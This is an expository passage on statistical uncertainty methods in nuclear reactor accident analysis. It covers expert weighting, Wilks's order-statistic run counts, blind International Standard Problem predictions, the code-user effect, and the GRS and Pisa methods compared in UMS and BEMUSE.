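The 2001 panel gave every vote the same weight. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for combining expert estimates, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low value, an equal chance of being above or below the middle value, and a 5% chance of being above the high value.

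Asked for the peak temperature in a LOFT test, for example, an expert might answer 900, 1000 and 1100 K. The measured peak in test L2-5 was 1077 K, between the expert's middle and high values. One answer says little about the expert, but a pattern emerges over many questions. In this invented example, two experts each answer 20:

| | Truth below low value | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Truth above high value | Calibration score |
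|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | – |
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert B is overconfident. The truth falls outside B's range ten times, when it should do so about twice. To calculate the score, the organisers first measure how far the results depart from the expected pattern:

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in each column and p is the expected share. D is 0.22 for A and 20.4 for B. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least that large by chance, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

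An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose A has an information score of 1.0 and B, whose ranges are half as wide, has 1.7. Multiplying each expert's calibration and information scores gives weights of 0.97 for A and about 0.0002 for B, so B has almost no influence on the combined estimate. Organisers can also exclude experts whose calibration scores fall below a set minimum.

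A vote of "high" cannot be scored this way because no measurement could prove it right or wrong. Organisers would have to ask for quantities, such as the difference in peak temperature between two past tests with different pump settings. Finding suitable questions would be difficult in a small field where many experts already know the main results. Answers from code runs would be easier to obtain, but experts would then score well for knowing the code. The Classical Model also doesn't test whether experts can identify everything that matters, so someone could answer all 20 questions well and still overlook an important factor such as dissolved nitrogen.

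### Whether random sampling makes panels unnecessary

Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011) argue in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* that analysts can rank inputs without convening a panel, which takes many hours of expert time. The analysts assign each uncertain input a range and a distribution, then run the code many times with random values for all the inputs. They then calculate how strongly each input is associated with the result, for example with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. Because this measure reflects both an input's effect and its uncertainty, it avoids Harold Lewis's objection to sensitivity analysis.

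The strongest argument for random sampling is that the number of runs does not depend on the number of inputs. The CSAU group had to cut its list to seven parameters partly because each extra one meant more runs to fit the response surface. With random sampling, analysts can vary 50 inputs in as many runs as they would need for seven. This addresses Pourgol-Mohammad's concern that many small omissions can add up.

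A longer list of inputs makes chance results more likely. In 130 runs, an input with no effect will typically have a correlation with the output of about 0.09, positive or negative, and about five in every 100 such inputs will exceed 0.17 by chance. A strong influence will still stand out, but the order of the weaker ones means little.

The more serious objection is that sampling ranks only the inputs that analysts chose to vary. Glaeser and colleagues describe an international comparison in which participants selected their own uncertain inputs, and they acknowledge that analysts must justify both this selection and the distributions. If an input's effect is roughly linear, halving the width of its range halves its contribution to the spread in the result, which alone can lower its rank.

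Prošek's 2023 calculation shows how much the choice of an input's distribution can matter. The break-flow coefficient, one of the most influential inputs, has a default value of 0.14 in the code. Prošek's distribution made values that low very unlikely, so he set the reference value to 0.93. This increased the flow out of the break early in the accident and made the pressure fall faster. A distribution centred on the default would have produced a different set of simulated accidents, and possibly a different ranking.

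Pourgol-Mohammad addresses omissions by correcting the calculated result using integral tests. The test results include the effects of every process that occurs in the rig, even those nobody ranked. They can show that something is missing but not what it is, and a scaled rig may not reproduce the full effect that the omitted process would have in a plant.

Sampling ranks inputs better than experts do when the code already models those inputs and good data support their ranges. Experts are still needed to identify processes that the code leaves out and to choose which result to rank inputs and processes by. The 2001 panel's difficulty with dispersal came from its choice of result, and more code runs would not have corrected it.

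## What a limited number of random code runs can prove

Analysts vary all the inputs at random mainly to get an upper bound on the PCT, though the same runs also rank the inputs. The CSAU group could not make enough of these runs, so it fitted a response surface and sampled that instead. Fitting a response surface takes many more code runs as the number of inputs grows. A quadratic formula that includes every product of two inputs has 36 coefficients for seven inputs and 861 for 40, and fitting it takes at least one run per coefficient.

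Westinghouse replaced its own response surface with direct sampling in a method called ASTRUM. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) accepted the further argument that analysts no longer need to add separate bias corrections like the CSAU group's, because each ASTRUM run follows the accident continuously from start to finish. But that can be true only of errors that the code's inputs can represent. TRAC, for example, had no model of dissolved nitrogen, and varying its inputs at random could not have corrected for that omission.

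### Why 59 runs are enough

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying result in 1941. Suppose the inputs vary over all their possible values, so that the calculated PCT has some distribution, and let Q be its 95th percentile. A random run has a 95% chance of falling below Q. The chance that n independent runs all fall below Q is 0.95ⁿ, so the largest of them exceeds Q with probability

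β = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The confidence that the hottest run bounds at least 95% of possible results is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. An analyst who uses the hottest of 59 runs as the bound therefore has a 95/95 statement, and the plant passes if that run is below 2200°F. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) gives the number as 58 because it rounds the exact solution, 58.4, to the nearest whole number, whereas engineers round up to 59.

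The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, because each run produces one temperature, either above or below Q, whether it varies five inputs or 50. Extra inputs may spread the temperatures more widely and raise Q, but 5% of outcomes still lie above it. Likewise, the sample size an opinion poll needs does not depend on how many things influence each voter. The runs do have to be independent random draws, so the formula would not apply if an analyst made 59 runs and changed only one input in each.

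The derivation also assumes nothing about the distribution's shape except that it is continuous. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, complain that engineers often misinterpret β. β is the probability that the procedure produces a bound above Q. If many analysts each made 59 runs, about 95% of them would get such a bound, and the rest could not tell from their own runs that their bounds were too low.

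### Using the second or third largest value

The largest of 59 values can be far above Q, so an analyst may prefer to make more runs and use the second largest. That value is too low if no run exceeds Q or if exactly one does:

β = 1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

This first reaches 95% at 93 runs. In general, the pth largest of n values exceeds the percentile γ with probability

β = 1 − Σ C(n,k) (1 − γ)ᵏ γⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to p − 1

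where k is the number of runs above the percentile and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With γ = 0.95, the third largest value requires 124 runs. Covering 99% of outcomes instead of 95%, with the same confidence, requires 299 runs even if the analyst uses the largest value.

The invented plant with a corrected mean of 1560°F and a standard deviation of 150°F shows what the extra runs achieve. Its true 95th percentile is 1807°F. If its temperatures follow a bell curve, the bounds would be:

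| Runs | Value used as the bound | Median bound | Range of the middle 90% of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 1900°F | 1807–2030°F |
| 93 | Second largest | 1875°F | 1807–1960°F |
| 124 | Third largest | 1864°F | 1807–1932°F |

All three bounds are usually too high, because the procedure can allow at most a 5% chance that a bound is too low. With more runs, the bound is typically closer to the true value and varies less.

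### How much the bound varies

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, tested the method on a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was about 27.7. They drew 1,000 samples of 59 values and recorded the largest value in each. Of these largest values, 940 exceeded the 95th percentile, within the range expected by chance, but they varied widely, from 22 to 132.

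They object that such a result is not repeatable. If a regulator repeats an applicant's analysis with new random numbers, the second bound has an even chance of being higher than the first. The same is true of any two independent estimates made in the same way, and it does no harm if both bounds are well below the limit. It matters for a plant with less margin. Suppose the invented plant's mean were 1800°F, which would put its true 95th percentile at 2047°F. The plant ought to pass, but the largest of 59 runs would exceed 2200°F about 20% of the time. The third largest of 124 runs would exceed it only about 1% of the time.

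### Repeated samples and failed runs

The guarantee no longer holds if an applicant whose plant fails keeps drawing new samples until one passes. If 5% of a plant's outcomes exceed the limit, a single sample of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of containing no violation. The chance that at least one sample passes rises to 22% with five samples and to 50% with 14.

Adding runs after seeing the results weakens the guarantee, even when the extension looks reasonable. Suppose the analyst makes 59 runs, finds one above the limit, adds 34 more and uses the second largest of the 93 results. Either number of runs would have been valid if chosen in advance. Deciding after seeing the first 59 results gives this plant a 7.5% chance of passing, so the true confidence is 92.5%. Analysts therefore need to choose the number of runs, the random numbers and the value they will use as the bound before they see any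 results.

Analysts also need a rule for runs that crash. Discarding these runs limits the sample to accidents the code can finish, and the crashes may be concentrated in the most extreme conditions. It is best to fix the numerical problem and repeat the run with the same inputs. If that fails, analysts can treat the crashed run as hotter than any completed one. With 93 runs and one crash, the hottest completed run then ranks second, which is still a valid bound. With 59 runs, only the hottest run can serve as the bound, so one unresolved crash leaves no valid bound.

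### The dispute over three criteria

US rules limit local oxidation and hydrogen production as well as the PCT, and statisticians disagreed about how many runs it takes to bound all three. In 2003 Guba, Makai and Pál argued for a joint bound, using a method that Abraham Wald developed in 1943 from Wilks's work. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the first bound and sets that run aside, then takes the highest oxidation among the remaining runs as the second bound and sets that run aside too. The highest hydrogen figure among the rest is the third bound. With n runs, each step excludes on average one part in n + 1 of all outcomes, just as moving down one place in a ranked list does, so the formula for the third largest value applies and gives 124 runs.

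The argument for a joint bound is that small risks can add up. In a 2013 example by Pál and Makai, each of two outputs broke its limit in two runs out of 100. Tested separately, each output had at least a 93.8% probability of staying within its limit, at 95% confidence. But the violations occurred in four different runs, so the probability of meeting both limits could be as low as 91.1% at the same confidence.

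Wallis disputed the 2003 analysis, and Makai and Pál replied in the same year. Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, then started from the regulations, which set a separate criterion for each output. On their reading, the analyst has to cover 95% of each output's distribution, and the confidence depends on how closely the outputs are correlated. If all three rise and fall together, 59 runs are enough. Otherwise, the chance that at least one of the three bounds is too low is at most 3 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 80 runs. Orechwa (2005) responded in the same journal with *Comments on 'Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes'*.

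The two sides were partly answering different questions. A simpler question is how likely a run is to meet every limit. Pál and Makai recommend a sign test, in which the analyst counts the runs that meet every limit and calculates a lower bound on that probability. If all 59 runs succeed, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes meet all three limits, however the outputs are related. With 100 runs, the same conclusion holds if one run fails, but not if two do.

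| What the analyst shows with 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of outcomes meet all three legal limits | 59, with no violations |
| Each calculated bound covers at least 95% of its own output | 59 to 80, depending on correlation |
| The three calculated bounds together cover at least 95% of outcomes | 124 |

A licensing decision strictly needs only the first of these statements. But the sign test does not measure the margin, since a run 1°F below the limit counts the same as one 500°F below. A regulator who also wants to know the margin needs calculated bounds.

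In November 2004 the NRC accepted ASTRUM, which uses 124 runs to bound the PCT, local oxidation and core-wide oxidation. That number is enough under any of the three readings, so the agency could approve the method without ruling that fewer runs would be inadequate. In slides it sent to the NRC in 2017, Westinghouse still aimed for joint limits on the same three outputs. It said that ASTRUM remained appropriate and that it had corrected how it processed the results.

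### What the 95% confidence leaves out

A 95/95 statement allows up to 5% of outcomes to exceed the limit. Pál and Makai illustrated this in 2013 with an imaginary device that had 2,500 equally likely states, 25 of them unsafe. In 55 of 100 trials, a sample of 59 found no unsafe state. The device meets a 95% standard because 99% of its states are safe, so when Pál and Makai call the verdict of "safe" in those trials false, they are really objecting to the standard. The NRC considered 95% high enough for a large break because the analysis already assumes that a piece of safety equipment has failed. It judged that above this level, uncertainty in the calculation was no longer a dominant influence on the reliability of emergency cooling.

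The meaning of the 95% also depends on which accidents the analyst samples. ASTRUM gives a complete break and a split in the pipe equal chances, although nobody claims they are equally likely in a real plant. A later Westinghouse method covered breaks of every size. The NRC asked Westinghouse to show that the assumption behind Wilks's theorem held when a single statement covered all of them, in a question reproduced in the company's *Requests for Additional Information* (2013). Pooling can hide a problem with one kind of break. If large breaks made up 10% of the sample and 40% of them exceeded the limit, only 4% of all outcomes would exceed it.

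The 95% confidence covers only sampling error. It holds only if the code and the input distributions are right. Analysts usually choose those distributions by engineering judgement, and in their 2002 paper Pál and Makai warn that the choice affects any conclusion about safety. They also point out that a code contains many constants that analysts decide not to vary. Any error in those constants affects every run in the same way and adds nothing to the spread.

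More runs cannot correct such errors and may make the bound less safe. Suppose nobody had noticed that the code for the first invented plant predicts temperatures 60°F too low. The calculated temperatures would then centre on 1500°F instead of 1560°F. The largest of 59 runs would still exceed the true 95th percentile about 70% of the time, because it usually lies above the calculated 95th percentile, which offsets some of the error. The third largest of 124 runs would exceed the true value only about 47% of the time. As the number of runs grows, the calculated 95th percentile approaches 1747°F, which is 60°F too low.

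Only evidence from outside the calculation can reveal such an error. In workshop papers from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2013), Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh ran a code 93 times for a LOFT test and compared the range of calculated temperatures with the measured ones. Their correction from test data also partly accounts for the user's choices and numerical approximations, which their random inputs did not cover.

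## Blind prediction exercises and the effect of the code user

Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues compared their 93 code runs with a LOFT test whose result had been public for years. Predicting an experiment's result before seeing it is harder. Since the 1970s, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's safety committee has sponsored exercises called International Standard Problems (ISPs), and in some of them many teams make such blind predictions of the same experiment. Several teams often use the same code, so the exercises also show how much a prediction depends on the code's user.

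### How a standard problem works

The first exercise was in 1973, when six American institutions calculated how hot, pressurised water escapes from a four-metre pipe. Aksan (2008), in *International Standard Problems and Small Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident (SBLOCA)*, counts about 48 exercises over 29 years, most of them on the behaviour of the cooling system.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures* (2004) sets out the steps for these exercises. A host laboratory offers an experiment and sends every team the same specification, which includes drawings of the rig and lists its materials, the instrument positions and the results to calculate. The teams discuss the specification at a workshop and have about six months to submit their calculations. The host then plots the calculations against the measurements, and the teams meet again to work out why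 the two differ.

In an open problem, the teams have the measurements before they calculate, while in a blind problem the host withholds them until the teams have submitted their calculations. The agency recommends blind problems wherever possible. Blind teams still receive the planned starting conditions. Because an experiment rarely starts exactly as planned, they often receive the actual conditions too, so that they have to predict only the accident and not how the operators deviated from the plan.

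### Blind and open rounds from LOFT to BETHSY

LOFT test L2-5 became ISP-13. *International Standard Problem 13 (LOFT Experiment L2-5) Preliminary Comparison Report* (Burtt and Crowton, 1983) compares calculations from 11 participants using five codes. Eight counted as blind because the teams had submitted their models before the test.

The cladding reached its measured peak of 1077 K at 28.5 seconds. The blind calculations put the peak between 10 and 50 seconds. Only a British team came within five seconds of the measured time, and its peak of 1155 K was 78 K too high. The prediction described earlier missed the peak temperature by only 5 K, so judging from it alone would have exaggerated how accurately this test could be calculated.

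Five of the blind teams used the same code, RELAP4/MOD6 (one with minor changes), and the same formula for the flow out of the break. The formula has a multiplier that the user must choose. For water below its boiling point, the teams chose 0.8, 0.85, 0.865, 0.875 and 1.0. Under identical conditions, the highest value gives 25% more flow than the lowest. The multiplier therefore affects break flow, which the CSAU experts had ranked among the six most important processes in a large break.

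The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000) summarises later exercises. ISP-25 used ACHILLES, a British rig with 69 electrically heated rods, to study what happens when nitrogen from the emptied accumulators pushes water into the core. Seven institutions made blind predictions with RELAP5 or TRAC, and the results varied widely, even between similar versions of one code. Three institutions then made open calculations, which were better, mostly because the teams had improved their treatment of the nitrogen.

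ISP-27 was much larger. It simulated a two-inch break at BETHSY, a French rig with a hundredth of a plant's volume. The host received 28 blind and 20 open calculations. Some blind teams predicted the overall course of the accident well, but many struggled to predict the break flow even though they knew the nozzle's characteristics. Results from teams using the same code again varied widely. The open calculations were generally better.

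Seeing the data beforehand did not always produce agreement, however. ISP-26 was open from the start, so its 18 participating institutions had seen the data when they calculated a small break in a Japanese rig. They reproduced the main events, but not the core water level or rod temperatures with satisfactory accuracy. Teams using the same code version got different results because they had prepared their input differently. The Japanese hosts made extra calculations and traced much of the scatter to the way the code's formula for drag between steam and water interacted with each team's nodalization.

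### ISP-50 and its accuracy scores

ISP-50 gives the clearest comparison of blind and open rounds, because the organisers scored both the same way. *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test* (Choi, Baek and colleagues, 2011) describes the test, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute ran in July 2009. Some Korean reactors inject emergency water directly into the vessel through dedicated nozzles, and the test simulated a break with half the cross-section of one nozzle. The results agreed very closely with those of the same test run a year earlier, so experimental variation can explain little of the disagreement among the predictions.

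The institute received 17 blind calculations and later 16 open ones. To score them, the organisers compared 22 measured quantities with their calculated values. For each quantity, they used a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into slow and fast variations, and calculated

AA = Σ |F(calculated − measured)| / Σ |F(measured)|

where F is the strength of the variation at each frequency. A perfect calculation scores 0, and a score of 1 means that the errors are as large as the signal. The total score is a weighted average over the 22 quantities. These are the scores for the first 2,000 seconds, for codes that more than one organisation used:

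| Code | Blind scores | Open scores |
|---|---|---|
| RELAP5 | 0.196, 0.267, 0.331, 0.634, 0.672 | 0.201, 0.262, 0.278, 0.302, 0.372 |
| TRACE | 0.320, 0.417 | 0.348, 0.353 |
| MARS-KS | 0.333, 0.340 | 0.322, 0.359 |
| ATHLET | 0.405, 0.411 | 0.310, 0.316 |
| APROS | 0.384, 0.397 | 0.298 |

Twelve entries have scores from both rounds. Their average fell from 0.377 in the blind round to 0.315 in the open round, an improvement of about 16%. Eight entries improved. The four that got slightly worse had all been among the six best blind calculations, so the open round mainly improved the poor predictions.

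KOPEC, a Korean engineering company, submitted the two worst RELAP5 calculations in the blind round. Over the first 24 seconds, before the core power had started to fall, both had error scores of about 0.40, compared with about 0.1 for most teams. An error that large so early suggests a mistake in the setup more than a weakness in the code's physics. In the open round, KOPEC's score for the same period fell to 0.096.

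Choi and colleagues think most participants improved their results by tuning the input and changing the nodalization. For example, the teams matched the break flow relatively well, apparently by using their own expertise to reproduce the measured curve. This shows that users can make the code fit this test, but a team calculating a real plant has no measured curve to match.

### Where the user effect comes from

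D'Auria introduced the term "user effect" in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions* (1990) after seeing many participants in standard problems get different results from the same code version. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines it as any difference between calculations of the same plant or rig that use the same code version and the same specifications.

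Nodalization is the most visible source of the user effect. In ISP-50, two teams used TRACE, one with 863 volumes and the other with 94 plus a three-dimensional model of the vessel. Their open scores were almost the same, 0.353 and 0.348, so using more volumes did not give a better result. A small part of a model can also change the results greatly. *The effect of code user and Boundary conditions on Relap calculations* (D'Auria, 2005) compares two nodalizations of a research reactor that represent the open surface of its pool differently and give very different results.

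Users also choose between closure relations and supply coefficients that the code lacks. The pressure lost at a bend or a change of width is

ΔP = K ρ u² / 2

where ρ is the density of the fluid, u its speed and K a coefficient that the user enters. If the pressure driving the flow is fixed, doubling K cuts the speed by 29%. Assumptions about such losses were decisive in ISP-25. For pumps and valves, users sometimes extrapolate from the behaviour of smaller devices.

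The starting state is another source of differences between users. A calculation should reach steady operation before the break opens, but some users start the accident too soon. Users also disagree about what the starting state is. The ISP-50 rig lost heat through its walls, so the operators ran the core at slightly higher power to compensate. One Korean team left the extra power out of its calculations. The NRC's team included it in the blind round but not in the open round, and another Korean team did the reverse. Choi and colleagues consider the right treatment debatable.

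The size of the time steps affects the result because many codes calculate the change over each step from the conditions at its start. Suppose a surface is 200 K hotter than the water and the difference shrinks continuously at a rate of 50% of its current value per second. After two seconds the true difference is 74 K. A calculation with 0.1-second steps gives 72 K, but one with 1-second steps gives 50 K. Codes adjust their time steps automatically, but users can override the adjustment to get past a numerical difficulty.

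Other differences arise because users misread facility drawings, make typing errors, or fill gaps in the specification with unchecked numbers. In the blind round, several ISP-50 teams entered the core power or the emergency water flow incorrectly. Experienced users may adjust for weaknesses they know the code has, so two competent people can also get different results.

The agency's list includes the compiler, the program that translates a code into instructions for a particular computer. Two computers may round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can make the code switch from one closure relation to another. Users don't choose this, so "user effect" is a slightly misleading name. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* (Aksan and colleagues, 1993) likewise found that the term hid other causes of disagreement.

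### Whether users matter more than codes

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 1998 report cites an earlier review of case studies and standard problems, which concluded that users have a "dominant effect" on the predicted behaviour. The report does not quantify this effect.

The ISP-50 scores only partly support the conclusion. Average blind scores for the five codes in the table ranged from 0.34 to 0.42, while scores within RELAP5 alone ranged from 0.20 to 0.67. RELAP5 users produced both the best and the worst blind calculations, so knowing which code a team used would have been little help in predicting its accuracy. But the RELAP5 range depends heavily on KOPEC's two calculations, and the teams did not all use the same version. The two teams using each of MARS-KS, ATHLET and APROS scored within 0.013 of each other. However, two teams per code is a very small sample, and equal scores can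 hide different errors because each score averages over 22 quantities.

*Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions*, a European study, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the user from that of the code. Six institutions independently calculated test A2-77A at LOBI, a rig at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. The test examined natural circulation, in which density differences move the coolant without pumps. The study focused on how the users' nodalization choices affected the results, and it also identified a few weaknesses in the models and the test data. But the six users worked with five codes, so at most two of them used the same one. If an ATHLET user and a TRAC user get different results, the cause may be the users or the codes. Separating the two effects would require several people to run each code, and preferably each person to run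 more than one.

The user effect matters in licensing mainly because random sampling does not reveal it. All 59 or 124 runs normally share one team's nodalization, so a poor choice shifts every run in the same direction. If the team analyzing the invented plant makes choices that put its temperatures 80°F too low, the bound is also 80°F too low. Treating users' choices as independent scatter with a standard deviation of 80°F would increase the plant's standard deviation from 150°F to 170°F and raise the 95% value by only 33°F. Aksan and colleagues wrote in 1993 that none of the methods for estimating uncertainty directly addressed the user's influence.

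### How well the remedies work

The 1998 report makes fifteen recommendations, based mainly on the common practice of organisations that do safety analysis. They fall into three groups:

- **Organisation and responsibilities.** Managers should say who is responsible for each task, and give reviewers enough authority, competence and time.
- **Competence.** Analysts need training, full documentation of the code, and practice in sensitivity and uncertainty studies. They should know how to show that a code is adequate before using it in a situation that nobody has assessed.
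- **Checks.** Teams should monitor and audit their own work, look for patterns in their failures, and use the code's overall balance of mass and energy to catch errors.

These are sensible, but most would apply in any engineering office, and the report doesn't measure how much any of them reduces the spread. It acknowledges that nobody can remove the user effect completely. It also says that people had expected a new generation of codes to reduce the effect drastically, but many standard problems showed otherwise.

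The evidence that training improves predictions is indirect. *User effect on code application and qualification needs* (D'Auria and Bousbia Salah, 2004) was a lecture at the first of a series of OECD seminars for passing on expertise, which continued in 2008, 2012 and 2016. Attendance at these seminars does not show that predictions improved. Two blind-era exercises on containment buildings, ISP-23 and ISP-29, provide better evidence, because the quality of the predictions was related to the teams' earlier experience with similar tasks. Experienced teams may also have had more staff or more time, so experience may not fully explain the differences in quality.

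Another remedy is to restrict the user's choices. ISP-20, which concerned a real steam generator tube rupture at the Belgian plant Doel-2 in 1979, came close to testing this. The organisers gave participants plant data based on an existing RELAP5 input file. The eight institutions calculated the main cooling system acceptably, but their steam generator results varied widely because users had modified the file, so a shared model helps only if users don't change it.

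Strict rules would make the results agree more closely, but not necessarily make them more accurate. If the rules required modeling the downcomer as a single stack of rings, every team would make the same error. Under the less strict 2004 ISP procedures, teams should follow the code's default values and guidelines or explain why they did not.

CSAU's eighth step is to use the same nodalization for the test rigs and the plant. Comparisons with test data then reveal part of the error caused by a poor nodalization, though the step does not prevent one. The ISP procedures encourage this practice through a request for at least one calculation done the way the team would calculate a reactor.

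The protection is incomplete because modelling a test rig requires details that modelling a plant does not. In ISP-22, on an Italian rig, the host had not specified heat losses well, and some metal structures stored far more heat for their size than a plant's would. Users had to decide how to represent both. A team can make those decisions well and still model the plant badly, or the reverse.

It is hard to say whether the spread has shrunk since the 1980s. Teams using the same code disagreed in ISP-13, in ISP-27 a decade later and in ISP-50 almost two decades after that, but each exercise used a different accident and rig. Showing a trend would require comparable tests scored the same way. Prošek and Končar (2022), in *RELAP5 and TRACE Simulation of Bethsy 9.1b Test with Accuracy Quantification*, returned to the ISP-27 test with newer tools. Such work can show whether the codes have improved,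 but not whether 28 teams would now agree in a blind prediction, because the measurements have been public for three decades.

### What blind prediction adds

An applicant's calculation of a plant accident is always blind, because nobody can compare it with the real temperatures and then correct the input. The error of a blind prediction is therefore a more relevant guide to how wrong the applicant's calculation might be than the error of a calculation made after the result is known. Harold Lewis's complaint about "matured" codes also applies to users, who can adjust their model of a test rig until it matches a known result.

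Blind exercises also reveal unsuspected mistakes. If KOPEC had calculated ISP-50 only after seeing the data, it could have corrected its input until the early discrepancy disappeared, and its published score would have been 0.372 instead of 0.672.

Such failures may overstate the error in licensing, because participants in a standard problem may be inexperienced or short of time, and an independent reviewer of a licensing calculation ought to catch a wrong core power. But the teams in these exercises had detailed specifications for a rig that had actually been run, and they could often learn from similar tests. Licensing analysts have no full accident in a full-size plant to learn from in the same way.

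Open rounds, in which teams can see the measurements, are most useful after a blind round because they help separate the users' errors from the code's. In the open round of ISP-50, most teams corrected their input, and their results came much closer to the measurements. But no code correctly calculated how the peak temperature varied across the core, and no calculation reproduced the second clearing of a loop seal, when steam pushes out the water blocking a U-shaped pipe between a steam generator and a pump. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these errors, since all the teams made them despite having the measurements.

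## International comparisons of uncertainty methods

The standard problems compared single predictions. In licensing, however, an error in a prediction does little harm if the stated uncertainty is large enough to cover it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore sponsored two projects in which teams had to supply a band of possible results as well as a best estimate. The Uncertainty Methods Study (UMS) began in 1996, and BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods – Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation) ran from 2004 to 2010. Both projects included two very different methods of calculating the band.

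### Uncertain inputs or past errors

Most teams now use a method developed by GRS, the German reactor safety organisation. They vary all the uncertain inputs at random and take the bound from Wilks's formula. The inputs can include coefficients in closure relations, material properties, the state of the plant before the break and sometimes the choice between two rival formulas. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007), GRS proposed the method in 1985 and published its first application to reactor cooling in 1994.

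The GRS method assumes that the code can represent the accident and that every important error enters through an input whose range the analysts know. They set the ranges from separate-effect tests or, where these are lacking, by judgement. The method fails if they omit an influential input, make a range too narrow or choose a poor nodalization. They cannot detect these failures from the output alone. Omitting an input usually narrows the uncertainty band, which makes the result look more precise.

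The University of Pisa developed a different method, which D'Auria and colleagues (1995) described in *Outline of the Uncertainty Methodology Based on Accuracy Extrapolation* (UMAE). Analysts simulate many integral tests with the code, compare the results with the measurements, and extrapolate the errors to the plant calculation. As a simplified example, if the code's temperatures were usually within 8% of the measured ones, a plant calculation of 1200 K would have an uncertainty band of about 96 K on either side.

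D'Auria and Giannotti (2000), in *Development of a Code with the Capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty* (CIAU), proposed building uncertainty assessment into the code, so that every calculation comes with an uncertainty band. CIAU sorts the conditions a plant can pass through into boxes, defined by ranges of quantities such as pressure, and stores a typical error for each box. The calculation of LOFT test L2-5 passes through 13 of these boxes. CIAU stores timing errors separately and combines both kinds of error in the final band. If the pressure is falling by 0.4 MPa per second and its timing is uncertain by 3 seconds either way, the timing error alone adds 1.2 MPa on each side.

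The Pisa method's advantage is that past errors already include the effects of nodalization and of unknown faults in the code, so analysts don't have to guess the range of a coefficient. However, the method requires a database, and only Pisa had built one, for RELAP5 and the French code CATHARE. Glaeser and colleagues say the effort involved is why no other BEMUSE group used the method.

The Pisa method's central assumption is that a code's error in a test rig is a fair guide to its error in a plant. This assumption can fail, as it did for TRAC, whose error in emergency coolant bypass changed sign between the smallest rigs and full size. The Pisa group checks that the errors in each box do not depend on the size of the rig or the type of accident, then tests the method on experiments left out of the database. These checks can only cover the sizes for which integral tests exist, all far smaller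 than a plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) adds that the method does not account for errors that cancel in a test. The method also cannot identify which part of the code is at fault.

The two groups did not quite agree on how rigorous the Pisa method is. The Phase VI report, which Glaeser of GRS coordinated, describes the method as having "no formal analytical procedure to derive uncertainties". A conference paper that Glaeser wrote with D'Auria and two others later the same year describes it as "based on fundamental statistics".

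### Five methods on one small break

In UMS, five organisations calculated the same experiment with five methods. GRS and Pisa used their own methods. The French institute IRSN and the Spanish fuel company ENUSA used methods close to that of GRS. AEA Technology, from Britain, also set ranges for the inputs, but instead of using statistics, its analysts chose combinations of values that they expected to give bad results.

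The experiment, SB-CL-18, took place in LSTF, a Japanese test rig with 1/48 of a plant's volume. It simulated a cold-leg break equal to 5% of the leg's cross-sectional area, with a loss of off-site power and the failure of high-pressure injection. The emergency cooling system could not supply water to the core until the pressure fell below 4.51 MPa, when the accumulators began to discharge.

The teams made about 340 code runs in total, and their bands contained the measurements. The methods gave similar bands for the pressure and the amount of water in the system, but significantly different bands for the PCT, which matters most for licensing. The organisers attributed the differences among the input-based methods mainly to the quality of the best-estimate calculation, how each team modelled LSTF, and the ranges chosen for the inputs. Pisa's two bands also differed from each other; the team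 had calculated ten earlier experiments with RELAP5 but only five with CATHARE.

After the study closed, Pisa found another possible cause of the disagreement when it recalculated the experiment with several versions of RELAP5 and the same input file. The version that two of the participants had used gave a PCT 170 K higher than the others, as D'Auria (2011) reports in *The Findings from the OECD/NEA/CSNI UMS (Uncertainty Method Study)*. Part of the apparent disagreement about uncertainty may therefore have been a difference between versions of the code. Neither team's list of inputs accounted for that difference. Freezing the code, as CSAU requires, would not have revealed it either, because a team can freeze the version that differs from the others.

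### BEMUSE returns to LOFT

BEMUSE had six phases. In Phase I, ten groups described the methods they intended to use. Nine chose random sampling of inputs, mostly with Wilks's formula, and Pisa chose CIAU. Phases II and III dealt with LOFT test L2-5, Phases IV and V with a large break at the Zion plant, and Phase VI covered the conclusions. Phase II had fourteen entries from laboratories, regulators' technical institutes and universities in eleven countries. The plant calculations also had fourteen entries, from a slightly different set of participants.

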